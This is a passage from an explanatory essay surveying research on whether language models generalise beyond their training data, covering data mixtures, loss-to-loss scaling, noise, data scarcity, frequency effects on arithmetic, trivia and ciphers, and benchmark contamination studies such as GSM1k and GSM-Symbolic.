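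Nguyen and colleagues call this dilution, because the mixture was always less robust than the best single source for a given test. But it was also more robust than the worst one, and a developer who doesn't know what pictures users will send may reasonably prefer a model that is moderately good on all of them. So adding sources doesn't always make a model more robust. Added material helps on a test if it is better suited to that test than the material already there.

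### Comparing losses on different texts

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied this approach to language models. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text kept out of its training and its loss on sets of test questions, counting only the loss on the correct answer given the question. Plotting one loss against the other gives a curve that serves the same purpose as the trend line for effective robustness.

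They used more than 6,000 checkpoints in all, with 200 to 800 for each set-up they fitted. The curves followed a formula called a shifted power law, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed in 2024 after studying a single type of model:

L_y = K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the same model's losses on two datasets, such as a sample of web pages (x) and a set of school science questions (y). E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that training on a given body of text can achieve on x and y, however large the network and however long the training. L_x − E_x is therefore the part of the loss on web pages that a bigger network or more training could still remove. The fitted constants K and κ (kappa) set the curve's scale and how it bends, respectively. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and improvement on the questions is proportional to improvement on web pages. If κ is greater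 than 1, the same improvement on web pages brings a smaller improvement on the questions as the model gets better.

With invented values of E_x = 2, E_y = 3, K = 1 and κ = 1.5, a model whose loss on web pages is 4 has a loss of about 5.83 on the questions. If further training lowers its loss on web pages to 3, its loss on the questions falls to 4. More text of the same kind moves a model along this curve without changing the curve.

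To find out what does change the curve, the researchers altered one part of the training set-up at a time, or compared models that matched in the other main respects. They used three pretraining datasets, which were C4, FineWeb-Edu (web pages filtered for educational content), and a version of The Pile (a mixed collection) without its copyrighted material. They also used different architectures, including Llama, which is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and can look back at every earlier token in its input, and Mamba, which carries forward a fixed-size summary.

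Changing the pretraining text shifted the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it a little. Changing the tokenizer usually had a minor effect, and switching between Llama and Mamba had very little. The size of the network, the length of text it could process at once and the learning rate made almost no difference.

The following results come from models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. Each figure is an average over five datasets.

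| Pretraining text | Architecture | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 are equally good at predicting ordinary text, but their losses on the test questions differ by 0.74. Changing the architecture but not the training text changes the test loss by at most 0.16.

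More than four-fifths of FineWeb-Edu's advantage of 0.74 comes from MMLU, the academic exam, on which the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. The C4 model is slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. So FineWeb-Edu does not make a model more robust in general. It probably contains more text that resembles an exam, just as Shutterstock presumably has more pictures that resemble sketches.

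*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that the data determines the curve, the loss determines a model's position on it, and the scaling law determines what it takes to get there. For claim 1, this means that more of the same text brings the general improvement that the weaker version predicts. A model generally needs different text to do better on a test than its loss on ordinary text would suggest.

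This seems to conflict with the experiments of Liu and colleagues in the previous section, in which more web text raised effective robustness on two of three tasks. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues compared models at equal accuracy. A model with more pretraining needed fewer labelled examples to reach that accuracy, so general web text made up a larger share of its total training data. The composition of the data had therefore changed along with the amount.

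Mayilvahanan and colleagues worked mostly with small models, training them on no more than about 20 tokens per parameter. They think much larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but they did not test this. Some publicly available models did not fit the expected curves, possibly because those models use the same parameters to read tokens in and to predict them.

Measuring loss instead of accuracy is a more serious limit. Mamba's loss on one set of difficult science questions followed the formula closely even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Such an improvement is real, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the right answer. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how well pretraining loss predicts performance on particular tasks. It found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases,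 and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

### Variety and noise

A larger collection of text nearly always contains more kinds of text, so the two are hard to separate outside controlled experiments. Lampinen, in *Rich data drive generalization*, a commentary on what linguists can learn from language models, suggests that some of the benefit people attribute to quantity comes from the diversity that accompanies it. Token counts can also be misleading because collections contain repeated text. In one standard training collection, Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times, or about 3.5 million tokens in total.

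Lampinen also argues that variety can help a model generalise even when it is unrelated to what is being tested. He cites a 2024 experiment by Misra and Mahowald in which the variety of words that filled a grammatical construction during training affected how well a language model extended it to new cases. In his earlier work with Hill and colleagues, software agents learned to follow instructions either by moving around a simulated three-dimensional room or by looking at still pictures of it. The agents that moved around were much better at understanding new combinations of familiar words.

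There is a plausible reason for this. If a construction always appears with the same few words, a model can predict the text equally well by learning the words or the construction. Varied words make the construction the better guide. The exceptions in MNLI helped BERT for a similar reason. (Small networks also tend to need a minimum number of different tasks before they learn a general rule.)

But these examples don't show how much of the improvement in large language models comes from variety. Lampinen also gives no measure of variety that developers could use to predict which additions will help, and Nguyen's mixtures show that a wider range of sources doesn't always help.

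Noise makes the problem harder, because a collection can be varied merely by containing a lot of rubbish. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, extended the scaling law with a measure of data quality, Q:

L(N, D, Q) = A / N^α + B / (D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is 1 for clean text and gets smaller as the text gets worse, and γ determines how much this matters. To estimate γ, the researchers trained a small network on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of C4. They damaged up to half of the passages by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones, and defined Q as the proportion of passages left intact.

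The best fit gave a γ of about 0.40. Subramanyam and colleagues take a value below 1 to mean that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than its quality. However, β was also about 0.40, so Q and D affect the loss in almost the same way. According to the fitted formula, damaging a quarter of the passages raises the loss about as much as deleting those passages, even though half of the tokens in a damaged passage are still correct.

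In a second experiment, on translation, the noise consisted of blanked-out tokens, and models tolerated it better. Damaging a quarter of the sentence pairs had about the same effect as deleting 18 per cent of the data. Random words may be worse than gaps because a model can learn false connections from them. The paper outlines how Q could also account for narrow coverage and repetition, but the experiments varied only noise, so they measure the value of clean text rather than varied text.

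Cleaning a dataset can also make it less varied. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* that automatic filters may misclassify rare but useful documents as poor ones. The researchers instead looked for a way to make the model more tolerant of noise.

### Training first on sequences that no one wrote

Before pretraining, Guo and colleagues briefly trained the model to predict sequences produced by 1,000 small recurrent neural networks. These networks generate one token at a time and carry forward an internal state that depends on the earlier tokens. Their parameters were random and never trained. The sequences look like nonsense, but each token depends on earlier ones in a way that a model can partly learn.

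They then pretrained the model on C4, replacing some of the passages with random tokens, and measured its loss on clean text. A model with a billion parameters was first trained on 65 million tokens of generated sequences. When 15 per cent of the C4 passages were noise, it needed 49 per cent less pretraining text to reach the same final loss as a model without this extra stage.

Starting with purely random tokens brought almost no benefit, and starting with an equal amount of extra C4 text brought little. Sequences of nested brackets, which have a strict but narrow structure, helped less than sequences generated by the recurrent networks. The researchers also made imitations of the generated sequences that kept the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples but lost any longer-range order. These imitations lowered the loss by at most 0.014, while the original sequences lowered it by 0.026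 to 0.052.

Variety mattered here too. Sequences from one or ten networks helped little, and the gains appeared at around 100 networks. With too few networks, the model may learn their peculiarities instead of something that carries over to text.

At the start of pretraining, the model that had gone through the extra stage gave more weight to random tokens when processing other random tokens than an untrained network did, so the stage did not directly teach it to ignore noise. The difference soon reversed as pretraining continued. The model without the stage relied more and more on earlier noise to predict later noise, while the model with the stage did so less.

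In this experiment, "robustness" means only how well a model learns from noisy text. The researchers did not test whether the model handled misspelt or unusual requests better. Some of the benefit also appeared when the pretraining text was clean. Based on the training settings, the billion-parameter model was pretrained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, less than 2 per parameter, so the advantage might shrink in a model trained for as long as a commercial one.

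Even so, the result counts against the idea that a language model is only a store of patterns from human text. The generated sequences contained no human text, so the model could not have learned phrases or question-answering templates from them. It must have learned something more general, perhaps a tendency to look for dependencies between distant tokens, which then made human text easier to learn.

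A defender of claim 2 can fairly reply that the generated sequences contain patterns of their own, and that the model still learned every word and fact from C4. The extra stage changed how quickly the model learned from human text, but it doesn't show that the model answers questions by any method other than using patterns from that text. However, claim 2 then has to include general ways of processing sequences as well as stored content, which moves it from the copying reading towards rule learning.

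### When new text runs short

Developers may soon have to rely on something other than more human text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (90 per cent confidence interval: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to be training on the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued. Training small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter would make that happen sooner.

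Estimates like this can change quickly. In 2022, the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They chose a later date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers. Counting those pages made their estimate of the high-quality stock five times larger. New text will not close the gap for long because, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes, the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly while the computing power used for training grows exponentially.

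Under the scaling law with corrected constants, the part of the loss due to limited data is 0.075 for Chinchilla itself and would be only 0.011 after 300 trillion tokens. If the formula holds that far beyond the experiments it is based on, more text of the same kind could improve average prediction only slightly. The formula doesn't cover text of a different kind, and Gwern argues that even a small reduction in loss could bring valuable abilities.

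One way to continue training is to repeat the same text. The usual scaling law cannot describe this properly because it treats every token as new. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore separates the number of different tokens, U, from the number of passes through them. A run of 10 trillion tokens could use 10 trillion different tokens once or 1 trillion ten times. The usual law predicts the same loss for both, but the model has far less to learn from in the second.

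Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that when data is limited, training on it for several passes does not significantly harm performance. Their formula replaces the token count with an effective amount of data, which grows with each pass but eventually levels off. Largely because of this finding, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the effective stock of data by a factor of two to five.

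Repeating data helps separate the effects of amount and variety because it adds tokens without adding variety. The first few repeats help because a model does not learn everything from a text in one pass. Later repeats help less and less, as one would expect if a model needs new content to keep improving. Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates improved models, which doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of the first few repeats. Going through a whole collection four times keeps its proportions the same, whereas a sentence that appears 60,000 times takes up training that could have gone to other text.

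Developers can also use a language model to write new training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of synthetic text and ordinary web pages by their loss on text kept out of training. For web pages rewritten in a cleaner style, the best mixture was about 30 per cent synthetic, whatever the size of the model or dataset. For pages rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 per cent in smaller set-ups to 30 per cent in larger ones. Text generated in the style of a textbook was less useful, and its best share was often below 5 per cent in smaller set-ups, though it grew with scale.

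Rewriting a page adds few or no facts, but it presents the same content in another form. The benefit of a 30 per cent share of rewritten text therefore fits Lampinen's argument that variety helps even in things that are not being tested. The benefit could also come from cleaner writing. The best mixtures were still mostly human text, and the rewritten pages took their content from human text.

### Sutskever and the end of the age of scaling

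Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the company SSI, told Patel in the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that the years from about 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling. Companies liked pretraining because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk investment. But data is finite, and he expected progress to depend on new research, as it had before 2020. He agreed that a hundred times more scale would make a difference, but he did not think it would transform everything.

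His deeper objection was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has read a tiny fraction of the text in a pretraining dataset and knows much less than a model. He argued that the teenager still understands that smaller amount more deeply and doesn't make the kinds of mistakes that models make. Finding another 300 trillion tokens would not answer this objection, because it is about how much a learner gets from its data.

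In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues were more optimistic about pretraining. They calculated that enlarging the network while keeping the dataset fixed could bring as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in well-balanced training compute before progress levelled off. They thought new methods would be needed after 2030, such as synthetic data, training on pictures and video, or learning more from each token. They expected these efforts to succeed because companies would invest far more in them once data became scarce. That extra investment is a reason to expect a serious attempt, but it isn't evidence that any particular method will work.

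The two sides disagree less than the phrase "end of the age of scaling" suggests. Both leave room for further gains from pretraining, and they differ mainly over whether these will come from scaling up the existing recipe or changing it. Sutskever allowed that developers might find a different recipe, and he mentioned reports that Google had found a way to get more out of pretraining with Gemini. Guo's experiment, though small, also suggests that the same human text can yield a better model.

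Sutskever also told Patel that one of the main strengths of pretraining is that nobody has to think hard about which data to use. He was right in comparing it with reinforcement learning, where developers have to design each task. But the loss-to-loss results show that the choice of data matters a great deal within pretraining too, since models with the same loss on ordinary text can differ widely on an exam. Sutskever came closer to this point when he said it is hard to know whether a particular failure occurs because the pretraining data happened to give too little support for the right answer.

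## Are models best at what their training data contains most often?

If a language model answers by filling in stored templates, it should do best on whatever its training text covers most often. In 2022 and 2023, three teams tested this prediction on arithmetic, trivia and simple puzzles such as ciphers. All three found that accuracy rises with frequency. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but people still cite the pattern as evidence that language models only mimic.

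### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, examined whether models do better arithmetic with numbers that are common in text. They used three open models with 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters, all pretrained on The Pile, which is public. The researchers counted how often each number occurs in it. They then asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", usually after a few solved examples, and calculated

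performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

These are some of the results for the largest model, GPT-J-6B. In the two conversion tasks, frequency means how often the number occurs near the unit of time.

| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Average accuracy (%) | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
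| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 |
| Years to months | 16 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5 | 38.8 |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

The model was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, even though the rarer numbers in the test occur millions of times in The Pile. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about equally well with both.

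They don't claim that frequency caused the gap. Round numbers such as 20 and 50 are common in text but also easy to multiply, so some of the gap may be unrelated to training data. The size of the gap also depends on how hard the task is. A model that gets nearly everything right has no room for a large gap, which may be why addition looks less sensitive to frequency than multiplication. In the conversion from decades to years, where the model only has to write a zero after the number, the gap vanished after eight examples.

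### Facts that few documents mention

There is experimental evidence that exposure itself affects how well models answer factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Even so, the accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about ten matching documents to more than 55 per cent on those with about 10,000.

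To test for a causal link, the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then deleted every document that matched a sample of the questions, about 30 per cent of the collection, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. The second training run was shorter, which made the new model slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

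Larger models knew more rare facts, but accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters, or in another passage over a quintillion, to do well on rare questions. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B, so the estimate is a very long extrapolation. They also doubted that more text, or more varied text, would help much. They compared five collections that different groups had gathered in different ways, including The Pile, C4 and Wikipedia. Trivia facts that were common or rare in one collection tended to be so in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

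The weakness on rare facts disappeared when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia paragraph into the prompt. The models then answered questions about rare facts more accurately than questions about common ones, as did people who answered the same questions with the text in front of them. The questions about rare facts were therefore no harder in themselves, but the models had not learned the answers beforehand.

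This is good evidence that coverage matters, but we can learn little from it about how models reason. Nobody can work out Dante's birthplace from a general rule, so anyone who knows it must have come across it. *CoLoTa* (2025) points out that earlier studies of rare knowledge tested memory for facts, not common-sense reasoning about obscure things. Even so, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that scaling has improved average performance but failures on rarely mentioned knowledge persist.

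### A common cipher and a rare one

The Caesar cipher, Chollet's example, is a better test of template filling because one rule covers every version of it. Internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ciphers and ten other tasks. (Autoregression is another name for next-word prediction.)

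One test sentence was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". Moving J back 13 places gives W, and so does moving I back 12. GPT-4 decoded the sentence correctly from the common shift-13 cipher, but from the rare shift-12 cipher it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

If GPT-4 had applied a stored template for the common cipher unchanged, it would have moved every letter back 13 places and begun with "Vdkk". Instead it wrote fluent English, with the right first letter and the right lengths for the first four words. It seems to have decoded part of the message and filled in the rest with likely words, though one example isn't enough to establish this.

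McCoy and colleagues had predicted that likely words would intrude. By Bayes' rule, finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second how probable the sentence is as a piece of text. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so the second factor wouldn't matter if the network estimated the first perfectly. Because its estimate is imperfect, several candidates seem possible, and the more ordinary sentence has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues derive this prediction from the model's training task, and don't claim that the model literally calculates the two factors.

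To test the prediction, they kept the cipher the same and varied the sentence. GPT-4 was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13 per cent when it was a jumble such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't. These differences can't be explained by how often the task appears in the training text, because each comparison used the same task.

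The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 scored 42 per cent on translation into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23 per cent on a rare variant. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. The researchers asked for each answer directly, although they knew that asking for step-by-step working can raise accuracy considerably. They claimed only that rare versions are harder for a model, not impossible.

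### The same tests on a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the same tests to o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. Five of the tests paired a common task with a rare one, such as forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words or from the second letters. Earlier models had shown large gaps between the two tasks in at least some of these pairs, but o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair.

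Because o1 scored close to 100 per cent, the researchers tried harder versions of the tasks. When sorting words that all began with the letter i, o1 did substantially worse in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order. On ciphers, shifts of 12 and 13 were equally easy when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but the shift of 12 was harder when the answer was less probable. The probability of the answer still had a large effect on its own, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

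o1 also reports how many tokens of working it uses, which gives a second measure of difficulty. It scored 100 per cent on ordinary acronyms and 99.9 per cent on second-letter ones, but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones. It also used more on the rare cipher. On the other three pairs, the numbers of tokens were almost identical.

These results are hard to explain if o1 had stored a template only for the common version of each task. It could also do the rare versions, though with more work or more mistakes. A defender of template filling could reply that o1's reinforcement learning included many such puzzles, so they were no longer rare in its training. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

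o1-preview is now two years old, and current models may well score equally on all these pairs. The acronym test shows why equal scores wouldn't be enough to rule out an effect of frequency.

### Why small models forget rare tasks

A correlation between frequency and accuracy doesn't explain why a model fails to learn something it has seen thousands of times. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by mixing two invented tasks into the pretraining text of OLMo models. They trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens.

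For each task, the researchers picked 100 tokens at random and assigned them the numbers 0 to 99. Each example consisted of two of these tokens followed by an answer. In the comparison task, the answer was one of two label words, showing whether the first token's number was smaller than the second's. One example read "address analyze pony", where "pony" meant true. In the modular addition task, the answer was the token whose number was the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, with 100 subtracted if the sum reached 100. The text never stated the numbers, so a model had to work them out from the examples. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model that had only stored examples would have to guess on those.

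The tasks ranged in frequency from about 1,000 examples in each training batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks at frequencies where smaller ones failed, and also answered the unseen pairs correctly. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies went from memorising examples to solving new ones.

Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a much simpler network that learns several tasks at once. Each task has a number of features, which are directions in the input that help to predict its answers. The usefulness of a feature is

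u = π × λ

where π is the task's share of the training examples and λ is how much the feature contributes to predicting that task. The researchers proved that the best network of width N (roughly, one with N neurons to share out) keeps the N features with the highest u.

Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the examples and a rare one 5 per cent, and that in both tasks the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's usefulness is its strength times the frequency of its task, so the common task's first four features have usefulness of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network of width four uses all its capacity on the common task, and a network needs a width of at least five to learn anything about the rare one.

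The small network does respond when it sees a rare example, but it then loses what it learned. Take a single neuron that has mostly settled on the common task. A rare example turns it slightly towards the rare task, and each common example that follows turns it back. If η is the learning rate, after G common examples the fraction of the turn that remains is about

(1 − 2η)^G

With a learning rate of 0.01, the neuron retains about 82 per cent of what it learned from a rare example after ten common examples, and 13 per cent after a hundred. If rare examples are a hundred steps apart, the neuron starts almost from scratch each time. A wider network can learn the common task well enough to make few errors on it. Small errors cause small updates, so the network keeps most of what it learned from one rare example until the next.

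If this explanation is right, the spacing of the examples should matter as well as their number. The researchers tested this by giving OLMo models either one comparison example per batch or larger groups at longer intervals, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The total was the same, but models trained with long gaps did worse on the task. Short gaps made almost no difference. So how often something appears in the training data doesn't fully determine how well a model learns it.

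The researchers also examined the updates to the neurons most involved in the comparison task. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed for the task, and the overlap varied widely from one batch to the next. In the billion-parameter model, the average overlap was close to zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task. Wen and colleagues proposed a similar competition for parameters to explain why a model's resistance to misleading patterns rises and falls during training.

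This limits what more data can do for a small model. Ten times more text of the same kind contains ten times more examples of a rare skill, but also ten times more of everything that overwrites it, so the task's share, π, stays the same. The scaling law also implies a limit. With the corrected constants, a model with a billion parameters would have a loss of about 2.17 even after unlimited text, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. If that formula is right, Chinchilla learned things the smaller model never would.

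The evidence for this limit is weaker than that for the frequency effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold for unlimited data. Training their simple networks for ten times longer brought no further improvement, but they did not test language models trained on far more text than usual. The two invented tasks may also differ from the rare skills that users care about.

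Despite this limit, a small network can learn a rare skill if the skill makes up enough of its training data. In the example above, raising the rare task's share to 10 per cent would be enough for a network of width four to learn one of its features. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a target task may be more efficient than enlarging the model. For claim 1, this means adding general text makes a model more dependable on rare requests only if the model is large enough to retain what the text contains about them.

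### Tracing answers to training documents

Kandpal's team had to decide in advance which documents were relevant to a question. Influence functions avoid this by estimating how much the probability of a model's answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. For a document z and an answer q, the estimate is

influence = −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the loss on the document and f(q) is the log-probability of the answer. ∇ is the gradient, which measures how each responds to small changes in the parameters. H describes the curvature of the training loss around the trained parameters, and its inverse converts extra weight on a document into a change in the parameters. H is too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

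In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, ranking documents from a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining text. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents were mostly different for each question. For simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. Many showed how to carry out the procedure in formulas or code. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence others similarly.

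This is evidence against copying in mathematics, though not in factual recall. The researchers ranked only a small sample of the pretraining text, so they could have missed documents containing the mathematical answers. But the sample was just as limited for the factual questions, and it did contain their answers. The method also estimates only the effect of slightly changing a document's weight, not the effect of removing every similar document. And it can't distinguish filling in a template from learning a rule, because a page showing how to find a slope could teach a model either one.

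### Separating the effect of exposure from mimicry

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, frequency strongly affected whether models learned a task, but the models that learned it could answer pairs they had never seen. This is why a frequency gap isn't generally a reason to doubt that a model is reasoning, although Razeghi and colleagues treat it as one. Exposure matters on all three readings of mimicry, because a model needs to see an item to copy it, examples of a scheme to store a template, and enough varied cases to learn a rule.

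The multiplication results are harder to reconcile with rule learning, since a model that has a rule for multiplication should be able to use it on both 23 and 24. These results and GPT-J-6B's average accuracy of about 40 per cent suggest that it had no reliable rule. But a model could have part of a procedure and make more mistakes with numbers it represents poorly. The frequency gap alone isn't enough to tell whether GPT-J-6B was using a partial procedure or recalling stored answers.

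Researchers could learn more by removing every message with a shift of 12 from the training text, leaving the other shifts in place, and training the model again. A model that learned the general rule should still decode a shift of 12 nearly as well as before, whereas a model with a separate template for each shift should fail. Researchers could also count how often 23 × 18 appears with its answer and how many multiplication examples the text contains. Accuracy on 23 × 18 should follow the first count if the model copies answers, but depend more on the second if it fills in templates.

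Wrong answers can also be informative, as with GPT-4's cipher, because misapplying a template produces different mistakes from partly following a rule. If a performance gap closes when a model writes out its steps, the model probably already had a usable procedure. Most of these tests require access to the training data or the model's written steps, but altering a well-known problem so that its usual answer becomes wrong does not.

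## What happens when a familiar problem is changed?

Researchers test for mimicry by changing a well-known problem so that it is less familiar but no harder, then comparing a model's accuracy on the two versions. A model that has learned the rule behind the problem should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorized the answer, or a method that works only on the original, should do worse on the changed version.

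Comparing a model's accuracy on the original and altered problems is fair only if they are equally difficult. If the altered problem takes more steps or involves larger numbers, even a model that follows the right rule will make more mistakes, for a reason unrelated to familiarity.

### Three ways to change a problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

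The simplest change is to the numbers. If Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 45 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, the total is 31 + 45 + 62 = 138. A model that had only copied the original answer would still give 190, while a model with a template for such problems would get the new one right.

Researchers can also add a detail that doesn't matter, for example that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is still 190, because small kiwis count too. But o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

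Changing the structure is more demanding. Suppose Oliver picks some kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. If he ends up with 190, how many did he pick on Friday? The answer is (190 − 58) / 3 = 44. The story is the same, but adding up the three days no longer works, so a model needs either a different template or an understanding of how the quantities are related.

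### How test problems get into training data

Contamination, the presence of test problems or close variants of them in a model's training data, can happen unintentionally. Developers collect web pages in bulk, and these include the test files themselves and blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss them. Similar questions also get into fine-tuning data, and some developers deliberately add test problems to raise their scores. Filters that look for exact matches miss paraphrases.

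*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports two measurements of the problem on MMLU. A web search found both the correct answer and a good part of the wording for 13.8 per cent of 513 questions. The researchers also hid one of the wrong answers to each question and asked six models to write it out. A model that had not seen the question should rarely guess the exact wording, but five of the six did so for between 13 and 21 per cent of the questions. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, never did, but it also scored only 29 per cent on ordinary four-option questions, which suggests a fault in how the researchers read its answers.

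The same researchers report signs of memorisation in 72.5 per cent of the questions. This figure is less convincing because it includes every question in which a model could fill in one missing word, and pretraining teaches a model to do something very similar with any text.

### New problems of the same kind

GSM8K is a public collection of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested how much contamination had raised models' scores on it. They had people write 1,205 new problems without help from a language model, and matched this new set, GSM1k, to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

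Human annotators also tested whether the new problems matched the old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models still did worse on the new problems. The largest fall was 8 per cent in the current version of the paper, although Zhang and colleagues' summary on the website of their company, Scale AI, gives 13 per cent. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the old problems. The leading models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no difference between the two sets.

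Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that some had partly memorised the test, but contamination doesn't fully explain the drops. One of the models with the largest drops gave GSM8K's problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had used synthetic data about the steps of solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model picked up GSM8K's lines of reasoning from that data without seeing the problems. Developers may also have chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

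Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 6 per cent lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right. It can't have copied the answers, because the problems did not exist when it was trained, but it could have filled in templates, because the new problems call for the same few operations as the old ones.

### New numbers and irrelevant details

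Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, made smaller changes and more of them. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. The solution steps stayed the same, and the numbers stayed in roughly the same range. They then made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, and another set by adding a clause irrelevant to the answer. Some of the results are below, as percentages of problems solved.

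| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One more relevant clause | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
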